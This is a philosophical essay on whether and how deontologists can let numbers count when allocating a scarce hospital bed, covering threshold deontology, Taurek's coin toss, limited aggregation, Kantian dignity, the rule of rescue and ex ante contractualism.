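People have used similar calculations to defend real killings. In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule (2005) supposed that each execution prevents 18 murders, a figure from a study of American counties. They suggested that executing 500 more prisoners in a year would probably save thousands of innocent people, or 9,000 if the rate of 18 held. They accepted that the statistics might be flawed and asked what would follow if they were sound. They also accepted that their reasoning would support torture under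 certain factual assumptions.

In *No, Capital Punishment Is Not Morally Required*, Carol Steiker replied to Sunstein and Vermeule that accepting threshold deontology does not commit anyone to the death penalty, even if executions clearly deter murder. *Killing in Good Conscience*, another reply, argues that their logic would justify other injustices by the state.

A threshold deontologist can answer the critic by counting victims as well as survivors. The hospital saves 1,002 people by killing 167, which is still six for each person killed. If justifying one killing requires saving 1,000 lives, justifying 167 killings requires saving 167,000. Cook's treatment of another of Alexander's cases supports this reply. The police have captured a terrorist's innocent brother and sister, and saving 100 hostages is just enough to justify torturing one person. If the police have to torture both siblings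 to save the hostages, Cook thinks both tortures are wrong.

This answer is principled, because a constraint protects each person separately. When the hospital killed a visitor in the twelfth year, her death saved six people and did nothing for the other 996. The torture that Cook would let the police finish is different, because one victim's suffering saves all 100 hostages.

Now suppose that the hospital kills only A and grows the cure from A's cells. The cure saves six patients a year for 167 years, so one killing saves 1,002 people. A threshold deontologist who counts future patients equally, treating later deaths as no less bad, has no reason not to add these lives together. This argument doesn't settle whether she should count them equally.

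| Practice | People killed | People saved | Saved per killing | Passes a threshold of 1,000 per killing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One killing | 1 | 6 | 6 | No |
| One killing a year for 167 years | 167 | 1,002 | 6 | No |
| Sunstein and Vermeule's 500 executions | 500 | 9,000 | 18 | No |
| One killing, with a cure that lasts 167 years | 1 | 1,002 | 1,002 | Yes |

The threshold has to apply to each victim and not to each decision. A critic might try to turn the 167 killings into one act by supposing that the hospital's board votes once to adopt the practice, or switches on a machine that carries it out automatically. That single decision would save 1,002 people, but it would still kill 167. If the threshold applied to decisions, anyone could escape a constraint by planning far enough ahead to cover many killings with one decision.

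Those who think that consequentialism takes over above the threshold cannot give this answer, because for them the threshold measures how much is at stake. If the hospital has to decide now whether to follow the practice, 1,002 lives are at stake, which is enough to reach the threshold, and the practice saves 835 more people than it kills. Defenders of this view could reply that a catastrophe has to happen all at once, but then they could not allow even one killing to prevent a slow disaster, such as a poison that kills six people a year for centuries.

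To block the sum, a threshold deontologist therefore has to require 1,000 lives for every victim. The same arithmetic made the sliding threshold match a weighted form of consequentialism. She can still say the weight comes from what the doctors would be doing to each person they killed.

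## Whether numbers count when no one is killed

In the refusal version of the base case, the doctors can either treat A or keep the bed for the six without violating a ban on killing or on using people, so a deontologist needs some other reason to choose. Setting aside whether people who are not yet ill have weaker claims, most people would favor the six because there are more of them. A consequentialist can easily explain why this matters, because six deaths are a worse outcome than one. A deontologist who accepts that explanation seems to have partly accepted consequentialism, and one who rejects it must find another reason to save the six or admit that there is none.

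### Taurek's argument for tossing a coin

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) concluded that there is no general duty to save the greater number. He discussed Foot's drug case, in which one patient, whom Taurek called David, needs a whole dose that would save five others.

Taurek thought that if the drug belongs to David, he may take it himself, and the five would be murderers if they killed him for it. He also thought that if the drug is yours and David is your friend, you may give it to him. Yet liking someone is a weak reason. If you had promised the drug to the five, or were an army doctor and they were your soldiers, your fondness for David would not release you from your duty to them. So if fondness is enough to make saving David permissible, you cannot have had a duty to save the five.

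Taurek also doubted that five deaths are worse than one. If you urge David to give up his drug because it would be worse for five people to die, he can ask "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five if they died, and worse for David if he did. No one stands to lose more than one life. Similarly, many people's minor headaches do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

Taurek would rescue five valuable objects from a fire before one, because their value to him adds up. But he cares about a person's loss because of what it means to that person. So when he has no special tie to anyone, he would toss a coin to decide which side to save, giving everyone an equal chance, even with fifty people on one side and one on the other.

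### Parfit's reply and Taurek's exception

In *Innumerate Ethics* (1978), Derek Parfit attacked the step from what David may do to what everyone else may do. He restated the argument with two strangers, X and Y. We can save either X's life or Y's arm. If Y had to choose, he would be permitted to save his own arm. If our duty has to match Y's, we have no duty to save X's life either.

Parfit replied, convincingly, that Y may save the arm because it is his, but that a rescuer who loses nothing either way does not have that permission. Likewise, A may refuse to give up a bed for six strangers, but it does not follow that the doctors, who are in no danger, may favor A. Taurek had already accepted that a rescuer may save the arm. He suspected that people who found this shocking half believed that they ought to give up their own arms for a stranger's life.

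Parfit also thought Taurek had confused how much suffering a person feels with how bad it is that the suffering happens. Nobody feels the combined pain of fifty headaches, but each headache is bad, and fifty bad things can be worse than one. Parfit added that we save the larger number because we give everyone equal weight, so more people count for more. A defender of Taurek can answer that a coin toss also treats people equally, since it would give the same result if A swapped places with one of the six, so equality alone does not settle the matter.

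Refusing to add up losses also affects trolley cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if five deaths are no worse than one, there is no reason to turn a trolley from five people toward one, and no reason not to turn it from one toward five. For reasons like this, few deontologists follow Taurek.

Taurek himself made an exception that may cover most hospitals. He imagined a volcanic island with many people at the north end and a few at the south end. He granted that the captain of the only Coast Guard ship may have a duty to sail north at once, but traced that duty to an agreement. The ship belongs to everybody, and people who do not know where they will be when the volcano erupts could all agree to a policy of saving the most people, since it gives each of them the best chance.

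A hospital bed that taxpayers have bought is more like the ship than like David's drug. If people expect to be equally likely to be A or any one of the six, a policy of saving the six gives each of them a six in seven chance of surviving, while a coin toss gives them one in two. So even Taurek could accept a rule that turns A away.

But he also saw where the agreement fails. If most islanders live in the north and know it, the southerners get less from the policy than they pay for, and could fairly ask for lower premiums or a different rule. People with a chronic illness that always needs a long hospital stay are in a similar position, because they know they would never be among the six.

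### Breaking the tie, or weighting the lottery

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger number without claiming that anyone suffers a larger loss. Scanlon thinks that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people object to principles on their own behalf. He therefore cannot simply appeal to the total number of deaths.

The argument starts with A and one of the six, Ben. Their claims are equally strong, so a coin toss seems fair. If Carla, another of the six, is added to Ben's side and the doctors still toss the coin, they do what they would have done if she did not exist. She can complain that A's life affected their decision and hers did not. *On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin 2017) reports Scanlon's objection that such a procedure does not give each person's claim "the same moral force". So Carla's claim breaks the tie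 between A's and Ben's.

Michael Otsuka objected that this argument tacitly relies on adding up people's claims. Carla's claim is no stronger than A's, so if we compared the two alone, we would have another tie. Carla's claim breaks the tie only because we consider it together with Ben's, which means weighing the claims of two people against A's. Nor can A's claim and Ben's cancel out and leave Carla's unopposed, as someone might reply, because A still competes with Carla for the bed.

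Otsuka seems right that the argument combines claims. This is a problem for Scanlon if objections have to come from one person at a time. It is a smaller problem for deontologists who merely deny that six deaths add up to a loss that someone suffers, because the argument doesn't involve such a loss. Kamm's position is more awkward because she defended the ban on killing A by comparing A's loss with each other person's loss separately. She can use both arguments only if there is a reason to compare losses one by one when we might kill someone but not when we are choosing whom to help.

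The argument also fails to show that Carla should decide the outcome, though it does show that she should make some difference. A weighted lottery would satisfy her complaint, because each new person on Ben's side would add a name to the draw. The doctors could put seven names in a hat and draw one. If they drew A, they would treat A, and if they drew any of the other six, they would treat all six, because the six do not compete with one another.

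| Rule | A's chance | Chance for each of the six | Average number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 3.5 |
| Weighted lottery | 1 in 7 | 6 in 7 | about 5.3 |
| Save the larger number | 0 | Certain | 6 |

The lottery saves about 0.7 fewer lives on average than simply saving the six. Its supporters think this loss is reasonable because the lottery gives some chance to A, whose claim is as strong as anyone's. With a thousand patients against A, however, the doctors might draw A's name and have to let the thousand die. This would be rare, but it is hard to see how the doctors could justify it to the thousand. If numbers justify giving the larger group a 99.9% chance, it seems strange that they do not justify saving the group outright.

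Neither the tie-breaker nor the lottery applies neatly to people with different amounts at stake. If A will die and Ben will lose a leg, there is no tie for Carla to break. Scanlon thought the tie-breaking argument could extend to groups whose claims are somewhat weaker than A's. *On the Moral Importance of Numbers* discusses whether it can, and notes that even writers who avoid aggregation elsewhere admit they may need it in these cases.

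### One life against many smaller losses

Suppose a hospital can pay for only one of three programs. The first saves one young adult's life, the second saves a thousand people from losing a limb, and the third spares a million people a day's headache. For illustration, we can score a death at 1,000 points, a lost limb at 50 and a headache at 0.01.

| Program | People helped | Points each | Total | Counts when a life is at stake? |
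|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a death | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Save limbs | 1,000 | 50 | 50,000 | Yes |
| Relieve headaches | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10,000 | No |

A utilitarian would choose the limbs. If that program were unavailable, she would relieve the headaches and let the young adult die. If there were ten million headaches, she would relieve them even if the limbs program were available. Under maximin, the principle of always helping the worst-off as much as possible, the hospital would save the life whatever the other numbers were.

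Limited aggregation gives a third pattern, in which the hospital should save the limbs rather than the life, but should save the life rather than relieve even a billion headaches. Alex Voorhoeve proposed a version called Aggregate Relevant Claims in a 2014 article and later defended it against critics. In *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (2015), he holds that a person's claim is stronger the more help would improve their life and the worse off they would be without it. On his view, a claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it, and we should satisfy the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

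To decide whether a claim is relevant, Voorhoeve asks us to imagine being the person who has it, and to care about ourselves as much as morality permits. You would be allowed to save your own leg rather than a stranger's life, so claims to keep a limb are relevant, but you would not be allowed to let a stranger die to avoid a headache, so headaches are irrelevant. However many people have headaches, everyone who compares the claims one by one from a morally acceptable point of view will agree that the life comes first.

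The test resembles Taurek's argument about David but avoids Parfit's objection. Voorhoeve uses the fact that Y may save his own arm only to show that Y's claim counts, and does not conclude that we may save one arm instead of a life.

John Halstead objected that Voorhoeve had adjusted the theory until it gave the verdicts he wanted. Voorhoeve answered that moral theories should fit our confident judgments as well as more general ideals. His theory draws on two such ideals, the equal value of everyone's well-being and the separateness of persons. The test also has some content independent of those verdicts, because we can ask how much people must sacrifice for strangers without thinking about groups. But people answer that question differently. Under the test, someone who thinks we must give up an arm to save a stranger's life has to say that no number of arms can outweigh a life.

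Kamm sets a stricter limit. She holds that no number of sore throats can outweigh a life, and has suggested that enough lost arms might, but she denies that saving 10,000 people from paraplegia could justify letting one person die. Voorhoeve, in *Why sore throats don't aggregate against a life, but arms do*, replies that her view about sore throats makes sense if the test is whether you may save yourself from the harm rather than save a stranger's life, and that paraplegia passes this test. He thinks it would be absurd for a public health service to save the one person instead of the 10,000.

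A ban on killing does not limit aggregation when no one would be killed. In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross discusses a vast number of people whose headaches will last another hour unless somebody kills an innocent person. A side constraint forbids this killing. But if ending the headaches only requires letting the person die, the constraint does not apply, and a deontologist who wants to save the person has to explain why the headaches do not together outweigh the person's life. Norcross, who is a consequentialist, argues that letting enough headaches outweigh a life is less absurd than it seems.

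### When relevance gives inconsistent advice

Limited aggregation has trouble when there are more than two groups or when people in the same group have different needs. Tomlin supposes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment, but that mild impairments are irrelevant when weighed against a death.

If we must choose between helping ten people with severe impairments and a hundred with mild ones, we should help the hundred. But if a third option is to save one dying person, the mild impairments become irrelevant and we should help the ten. The dying person, whom we do not save, thus changes our choice between the other two groups. Voorhoeve and Kamm reply that it would be disrespectful to let someone die for the sake of mild impairments, but not for the sake of severe ones. Tomlin finds this reply convincing. He also sees no great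 problem if "ought to be chosen over" is not transitive. A utilitarian might also choose A over B, B over C and C over A, if losing to A in particular would make C miserable.

In Tomlin's own objection, a lifeboat crew is heading for a hundred people with mild impairments, because together they outweigh ten people elsewhere with severe ones. Then the crew learns that somebody in the larger group is also dying. If the strongest claim anywhere in the case determines which others count, the mild impairments no longer do, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The crew must therefore turn around *because* it could have saved an extra life. The appeal to respect does not help, since turning around does not show respect for the dying person.

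If we instead compared each claim only with the claims on the other side, the lifeboat would stay on course. But suppose the claims of ten people with severe impairments only just outweigh the claim of one dying person. Now add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side, and a billion people with the same impairment to the other side. The single mild claim counts because it competes with severe impairments, but the billion mild claims don't count because they compete with a death. The single claim could therefore tip the decision toward the smaller group. Tomlin had accepted the theory before he found these results, but he thought that together they were good reason to reject it.

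One way to repair the theory is to match claims in stages. We ask whether enough relevant claims on the other side match the strongest claim, then turn to the next strongest, and so on. For the lifeboat crew, the ten severe impairments would match the death, and the crew would then go on because of the hundred mild ones.

Some matching rules run into another problem, which Joe Horton raised in 2018. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, illustrates it with two hospital wards. Ward A has a dying man, and Ward B has a thousand people who will each lose a finger. Lost fingers don't count against a death, so the hospital sends its resources to Ward A. Then a hundred people who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward A, and five arrive in Ward B. Suppose that four limbs match a life and two fingers match a limb. If the hospital first matches the death with the five limbs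 in Ward B, the limbs outweigh the death. The thousand fingers then outweigh the hundred limbs in Ward A, so the hospital switches to Ward B, even though Ward A received twenty times as many of the new patients.

Horton argued that any limited view that avoids this result has a different one, in which merging wards reverses the verdict. Hart agrees that the first result is devastating, but thinks a careful limited view can avoid it. For example, if the hospital cancels limbs against limbs first, the dying man and 95 people who will lose a limb remain in Ward A, against only fingers in Ward B. The second result is unavoidable, as four groups show:

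| Choice | Who wins under limited aggregation |
|---|---|
| One death, or five lost limbs | Five lost limbs |
| A hundred paraplegias, or a thousand lost fingers | A thousand lost fingers |
| One death, or a thousand lost fingers | One death |
| A hundred paraplegias, or five lost limbs | A hundred paraplegias |

Suppose an administrator puts the dying man in a ward with the people facing paraplegia, and the people facing the loss of limbs in a ward with those facing the loss of fingers. The hospital then has to choose between the two wards. The first two rows suggest that it should choose the ward with the limb and finger patients, but the last two suggest that it should choose the ward with the dying man.

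Hart denies that two winning groups must still win when we combine them. You can pick the better player in every position and still lose the match because your opponent's players work well together. On a limited view, claims interact too, since losing a finger matters when compared with paraplegia but stops mattering when a life is at stake. This is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, but it will not persuade a utilitarian, because we can watch footballers work together, while the two sides dispute whether a finger and a stranger's life interact at all.

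Applying the theory to a hospital's whole budget is harder still. Tomlin imagines a trust with $1 million to spend. It could buy two life-saving operations at $500,000 each, a billion headache pills at a tenth of a cent each, or one operation and half a billion pills. No two patients are in direct competition, because the trust could always afford to help both.

Suppose instead that the trust can save a dying person very cheaply and also help either a few people with severe impairments at great expense or a huge number with mild impairments at little cost. If it ignores the mild impairments because they are irrelevant when compared with death, it will spend nearly everything on the few. But it will save the dying person anyway, so it need not ignore the mild impairments out of respect for that person.

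### A formal result on combining the two ideas

Economists have approached the same conflict by ranking whole distributions of well-being. In *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Satisfy the Principles* (2023, revised January 2025), Sakamoto tries to combine two principles. The aggregation principle is that a small loss to one person should not prevent large gains for enough other people. The non-aggregation principle is that a large gain for the poorest person, if they are below a poverty line, outweighs small losses to any number of the richest.

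The two principles conflict if "enough" means a fixed number of people, though both sound modest. Suppose that six people are poor and 3,600 are rich. Suppose also that a gain of 10 for a poor person outweighs a loss of 1 to each rich person, and that a loss of 2 to one person is acceptable if at least 100 others gain 5 each.

1. Give each poor person 10, one at a time. Each time, every rich person loses 1, so the rich end up 6 worse off.
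2. Take 2 from a poor person and give 5 to each of 100 rich people. Do this six times for each poor person, choosing a new hundred each time. The poor lose 12 each, and every rich person gains 5 once.

The poor have gained 10 and lost 12, and the rich have lost 6 and gained 5, so everyone is worse off. Yet according to the two principles, each step left things at least as good as before. Sakamoto proves that no consistent ranking satisfies both principles together with the rule that an outcome is better if everyone is better off in it.

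The conflict disappears if "enough" means a large enough *share* of the population. Sakamoto proves that some rankings then satisfy both principles, treat everyone impartially, prefer outcomes that are better for someone and worse for nobody, and do not count it as a loss when well-being moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions. One such ranking scores an outcome by adding

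*w* × (the total amount by which people fall below the poverty line, as a negative number) + (1 − *w*) × (average well-being),

where the weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the size of the population.

The score violates a condition called replication invariance, which requires that if one policy is better than another for some population, it is also better for two copies of that population. With *w* at 0.2, suppose that a policy costs one poor person 10 and gives nine people above the poverty line 5 each. The poverty part of the score falls by 2 and the average part rises by 0.8 × 3.5 = 2.8, so the policy is an improvement. If two identical towns adopt the policy and are scored together, the poverty part falls by 4 but the average part still rises by only 2.8. The policy then makes things worse, which is odd given that it improves each town scored separately.

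The ranking also fails to protect one person against large gains for others. Sakamoto gives an example with the same weight, a poverty line of 0 and a population of 100 million. One person falls from 0 to −100 so that everyone else can rise from 100 to 200, and the score goes up from about 80 to about 140. Sakamoto suggests capping how much extra well-being can count, but gains to people who are already well off would then count for almost nothing.

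The impossibility proof depends on following a chain of comparisons to its end. Voorhoeve's theory escapes the proof because it does not rank outcomes in a single order, though Horton's and Tomlin's cases show what giving up such an order involves. In the base case, the non-aggregation principle would not protect A against the six, because it only forbids denying someone a large gain to spare well-off people small losses, and each of the six stands to lose their life.

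### Two accounts of Kantian dignity

Kantians often say that a person's worth is beyond price, which might seem to rule out counting lives. Kerstein (2024), in *Kantian Dignity and the Allocation of Scarce, Life-Saving Resources*, compares two accounts of this worth. On the orthodox account, each person has *incomparable* worth, so five people are worth neither more nor less than one. Doctors who gave the bed to the six because they thought six people were worth more than one would therefore fail to respect A's dignity.

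On Kerstein's own account, people have *pre-eminent* worth. No number of cats, and no amount of money, is worth as much as one person, but twenty people may be worth more than one. The account also includes a ban on using anyone merely as a means, which takes priority over everything else in it. So the doctors may not cut up a healthy visitor, but they may keep the bed for the six. They may also hold a lottery instead, since treating people as having incomparable worth is one way of treating them as having pre-eminent worth. Kerstein rejects a stricter rule that would always require a lottery, because it would make us draw lots between five people and 50,000.

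The two accounts also differ about choices between two individual patients. Suppose one ventilator could give a 13-year-old decades of life or a 60-year-old only a few years. The orthodox account requires a lottery. On Kerstein's account, doctors may save the child without one, because preserving people for longer is one way to respect their worth, much as we might respect great paintings by preserving them.

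Kerstein's account has some uncomfortable results. He imagines Danny, a land speculator who stopped clinics from opening in Cindy's neighborhood and so helped to shorten her life. With treatment, Danny would live for 20 years and Cindy for ten. Because Danny's misconduct has not lowered his worth, the account implies that choosing Cindy straightaway would be disrespectful, though perhaps not wrong all things considered. It also implies that saving five severely demented patients instead of one other person would probably be disrespectful, because the five may no longer count as persons.

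Even an orthodox Kantian, who cannot say that the six are worth more than A, may be able to justify saving them. She could argue that each of them has a claim equal to A's and that a coin toss would ignore five of them. She would then need to answer Otsuka.

### Counting people without becoming a consequentialist

A deontologist can let numbers decide the refusal version because views about aggregation and views about constraints are independent. As Tomlin notes, someone could add up everything, including headaches, when deciding whom to save, and still refuse to kill one person to get the same result. Conversely, someone could think that headaches never add up to something worse than a death and still be a consequentialist who always aims at the best outcome. On most deontological views, Taurek's David may keep his own drug, even if a stranger who owned it ought to give it to the five. A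 strict consequentialist would deny him that permission.

A deontologist can save the six because they are the larger group without giving up her view, as long as she does not decide by numbers in the same way when saving them requires killing. A threshold deontologist can let numbers count even then, but only if enough people would be saved for each person killed.

How far she should add up harms in the refusal version is less clear. Adding them up without limit is consistent and compatible with a ban on killing, but it means letting A die if enough people would otherwise have headaches. Many deontologists accept constraints because they think a person's life should not be at the disposal of other people's minor interests, and limited aggregation fits this thought much better. But they then have to accept that merging two wards can change which patients to help.

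None of these puzzles affects the base case, because all seven people's lives are at stake. They matter when critics raise the numbers. If 1,440 patients each need the bed for an hour to survive, a limited aggregationist will deny it to A. If they each need it only to cure a sore throat, she will give it to A, even if there are a million of them.

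## Patients who have not yet arrived

If all seven patients were waiting outside the unit, a deontologist who lets numbers count could give the bed to the six. But when A needs the bed, the six are still at home. They would arrive later than A, they might not arrive at all, and nobody knows who they are. People often treat these three differences as one, although they don't always occur together.

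Suppose six named people have heart operations booked over the next 60 days, and each will certainly need the bed for ten days afterwards. They differ from A only in timing. If each has a one in two chance of needing the bed, their need is uncertain too, but the hospital still knows their names. A hospital in a large city may instead be sure that six people will have severe heart attacks in the next 60 days without knowing who they will be.

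Timing seems to matter very little by itself. If the five patients in Foot's drug case had telephoned to say that they were an hour away, the doctors would have had no better reason to give the whole dose to one person. A delay matters mainly because it makes the later need less certain. For example, another hospital might free a bed in the meantime.

Someone might say that the doctors owe more to A because they have met A. *Ethical conflicts during the process of deciding about ICU admission* takes this idea from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting a suffering person face to face creates a responsibility toward them. But Levinas did not discuss the patients a doctor has not met, and the article concludes that justice limits what a doctor owes the patient they have met. The duty would fall on A's own doctor, and it is less clear that it binds whoever writes the hospital's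 admission rules.

### The value of an empty bed

Suppose that each of the six arrives with probability *p*. Treating A saves one life for certain, and refusing A saves 6*p* lives on average, which is more than one when *p* is above 1/6. If A has only a probability *q* of recovering in the bed, refusing A saves more lives on average when *p* is above *q*/6. If *q* is 30%, for example, that threshold is 5%.

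These averages do not show how often the doctors would refuse A without saving anyone else as a result. If the six fall ill independently, the chances are as follows.

| Chance that each of the six comes | Average lives saved by refusing A | Chance that nobody comes | Chance that two or more come |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.6 | 53% | 11% |
| 1 in 6 | 1 | 33% | 26% |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 2% | 89% |
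| 9 in 10 | 5.4 | Almost none | Almost certain |

At the break-even point, there is a one in three chance that A dies while the bed stands empty for 60 days. A consequentialist who counts only lives is indifferent because a one in four chance of saving two or more people offsets that risk.

In an epidemic, arrivals are not independent. Suppose there is a one in five chance of a new wave, which would bring all six patients, and otherwise nobody will come. Refusing A then saves 1.2 lives on average, the same as if each of the six had a separate one in five chance of arriving. But the chance that nobody comes is 80% instead of 26%.

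Doctors have to gamble on such a forecast only if they think they may not remove A later.

### The rule of rescue

The rule of rescue is the pull to save an identified person in imminent danger at almost any cost. *The normative significance of identifiability* (Żuradzki 2018) traces the discussion to the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in 1968 that if a six-year-old girl needed thousands of dollars for an operation to prolong her life until Christmas, strangers would flood the post office with coins. Schelling added that few people would donate if they heard that Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate without a sales tax, causing slightly more preventable deaths.

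The intuition that we should favor an identified patient needs a justification. Norman Daniels defends a similar view on grounds of fairness. When one person faces certain death and many others each face a small risk, he thinks that concentration of risk is itself a reason to help that person. In the base case, this favors A. Żuradzki objects that the principle does not consistently favor identified people. Suppose we can save either Anthony or one of four other men, without knowing which. Saving Anthony leaves the four with no chance, while the other option gives each of them one chance in four, so fairness in spreading chances favors saving the unidentified man. Caspar Hare doubts that chances matter in this way, because someone who dies is hardly better off for having had a good chance of living.

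Żuradzki also describes a dispute over whether to spend limited money in Africa on treating people with AIDS or on preventing new infections, which may save more lives. Dan Brock and Daniel Wikler argued that statistical lives, those of people nobody can identify in advance, are "just as real as identified lives". Johann Frick replied that there are moral reasons to give priority to people who are already sick, partly because we can identify them.

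Putting urgent cases first can also create more of them. Wiebe, Kelley and Kirsch (2022), in *When the rule of rescue fails to rescue*, describe hospitals that postponed elective surgery during the pandemic and went on treating urgent patients first for months or years. Some of the people waiting became urgent cases, which earlier treatment could often have prevented. In one study they cite, 20% of people waiting for a new hip or knee considered their state of health worse than death. They do not want to abandon rescue, but they question whether urgent cases should always come first. Most people on a surgical waiting list are already known to the hospital, so their disadvantage is that they are not yet in danger.

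The phrase "at any cost" can also include harm to the patient. *Harming patients by provision of intensive care treatment* considers patients with perhaps a 5% chance of survival, whom intensive care may deprive of a good death. It argues that a duty to rescue ignores what such patients go through and cannot explain why doctors should stop treatment after a trial period. This objection does not apply to A, who will recover.

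Doctors already depart from the rule in small ways. The Incidental Economist's *Personal benefit vs population health* quotes the physicians Peter Ubel and Reshma Jagsi, who point out that clinicians forgo antibiotics of marginal benefit to one patient for the sake of others. In *The Journey Towards Withdrawal*, a set of interviews, a nurse worried that long stays in intensive care might make other patients wait too long and deteriorate, though the nurses were discussing patients whom further treatment would not help.

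A more moderate rule would give an identified person some extra weight. If A counts as two people, refusing A is better when 6*p* is greater than two, or *p* is above 1/3. If A counts as six or more, the doctors should treat A even when the six are certain to come. Such a rule would need a justification for the particular weight it assigns.

### Complaints before and after the event

Contractualist theories, such as Scanlon's, are based on the objections that people can make on their own behalf. The six are hard to fit into such a theory because, when the decision is made, nobody can say who they are.

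Suppose the hospital serves 600,000 people. If six of them will need the bed, each resident's chance of being one of the six is 1 in 100,000. According to ex ante contractualism, which Frick defends, we should discount each person's complaint by how unlikely the harm to them is at the time we act. A faces near-certain death and everyone else faces a tiny risk, so A has by far the strongest complaint. According to ex post contractualism, we should consider the complaints people will have once the outcome is known. If we save A, six people will have died, each with a complaint as strong as A's would have been.

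The ex ante view again faces the charge of absurdity, even though nobody is killing A. If 1,440 residents would die for lack of the bed, each resident's risk of dying that way is still about 1 in 417. A theory that compares these complaints one at a time would still imply that A should get the bed.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) examines a similar case from Frick. Jones is trapped in a mine and will die unless we pay for an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of a hundred future workers, which would save two lives on average. Frick first compares Jones with one of these workers. Obviously we should save Jones from certain death rather than lower one worker's risk by two percentage points. The other workers each have the same complaint as that one, so none of them has a complaint as strong as Jones's, and we should rescue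 him.

Rüger replies that these small risks are unlike a million headaches, because a worker who dies suffers the whole loss. He adds that an ex post contractualist can take probability into account. The safety work has only about a 60% chance of saving at least two lives, so she may be able to rescue Jones as well.

Frick admits that his view goes too far if a thousand workers are at risk and the safety work would save twenty. He then appeals to a further principle about the general loss of life. Rüger objects that any theory can avoid verdicts that look bad by borrowing from utilitarianism.

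The ex ante view is attractive because ordinary life is full of small risks. Suppose one child has a virus that will kill her unless she is vaccinated. One vaccine is certain to save her but will paralyze one of her legs, and another gives her a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. It seems reasonable to choose the risky vaccine for her sake. Frick argues that we should then choose it for each of a million children in the same position. An ex post contractualist has to object, because about a thousand of them will die, and each death is worse than a paralyzed leg. Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that principles that refuse to add up harms would forbid all action if applied to everyday risks. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but has since changed his mind, and he credits Frick.

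*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents a dilemma for contractualists. If they look at actual outcomes, they can hardly justify most public policy, and if they look only at expected outcomes, it is unclear how their view differs from cost-benefit analysis. Jussi Suikkanen proposes considering both the harms people end up suffering and the risks they have to live with.

The argument about vaccines does not carry over directly to A, because each child gains from the risky vaccine, whereas A gains nothing from being turned away. But, as with Taurek's islanders, the result changes if we ask before anyone falls ill, because everyone then has reason to want a policy that favors the six. Ex ante contractualism therefore seems to favor the six on Monday, when no one is ill, and A on Tuesday, after A has fallen ill.

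Frick answers with a test that requires each act to be justifiable to each person when we perform it. He devised it for medical experiments on people chosen by lot. Everyone might expect to benefit from such a scheme before the lots are drawn, but the researchers would still have to justify the experiment to the person chosen. By the same reasoning, the doctors would still have to justify to A their refusal, even with the policy in place. The islanders would likewise have to explain why their agreement still binds the people the ship leaves behind.

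### Whether it matters that we know who they are

On Frick's view, identifying someone matters because it changes what we can justify to that person. Żuradzki argues that this makes the right act depend on facts that should not matter. Suppose a blood test could show which six residents will need the bed. If the test is simple and free, Frick would treat the six as identified people with claims as strong as A's. If it is extremely expensive, their complaints are only those of people facing small risks, and A gets the bed. An improvement in laboratory methods could change which patients a hospital ought to save, even though nothing about the patients had changed. A hospital that wanted to treat A would also have a reason not to identify the six.

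It is also unclear what counts as identifying a person. Żuradzki doubts that knowing a surname, an ID number or a genotype could give a public official a moral reason to save one person instead of another. If seeing someone's face makes a difference, he wonders why seeing a finger would not.

Rüger makes a similar point with a villain who has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. Zeta is in a box of ordinary glass, and the other 25 are behind heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta, which will kill her, or at the other boxes, which will leave the 25 slightly but permanently disfigured by flying debris. Any contractualist will tell you to spare Zeta. Now suppose the boxes are painted opaque, and neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. If full health scores 10, disfigurement 9.5 and death 0, each hostage can expect 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box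 and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should then let one person die to spare 25 people a minor harm. Rüger finds it incredible that painting the boxes could change what you should do.

A defender of the rule of rescue might give identified people priority only over people who are statistical in a stricter sense. Żuradzki distinguishes people whom we merely cannot identify from cases in which no fact settles who would have died. After a mass vaccination, for example, there may be no fact about which people the vaccine saved. Hare gives identified people extra weight only when comparing them with people who are statistical in this strict sense. He also thinks two statistical people have a stronger claim than one identified person, so even on his view the six outweigh A if they are sure to come.

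### Victims whose fate is already fixed

Otsuka (2015), in *Risking life and limb*, tested these views with a sequence of cases. A comet is bringing a disease that will kill millions of people unless the government acts. One method of stopping it will make Bob Johnson, a Floridian, lose a leg. The other gives each of forty million Californians a 1 in 40 million chance of dying. These cases involve causing harm, which raises further questions about constraints on killing, but they also help answer whose complaints count. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, added a case called Gas.

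| Case | What settles who dies | Chance of at least one death | Average deaths | May the government choose California, on Steuwer's view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A gene that one Californian already has | Certain | 1 | No |
| Wheel | A random wheel that picks one person | Certain | 1 | Yes |
| Guns | A separate random gun aimed at each person | 63% | 1 | Yes |
| Gas | One random event that kills everybody or nobody | 1 in 40 million | 1 | Yes |

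In Dust, it seems clear that Bob should lose his leg, since otherwise someone will die. Nobody knows who the victim would be, but the Californian with the gene already exists and is certain to die if the government chooses California. Otsuka thinks Bob should lose his leg in Wheel too. Steuwer disagrees, because before the wheel spins, no particular person is certain to die. He holds that we owe a justification to each actual person, and that a justification addressed to "whoever turns out to be the victim" is not yet addressed to anybody.

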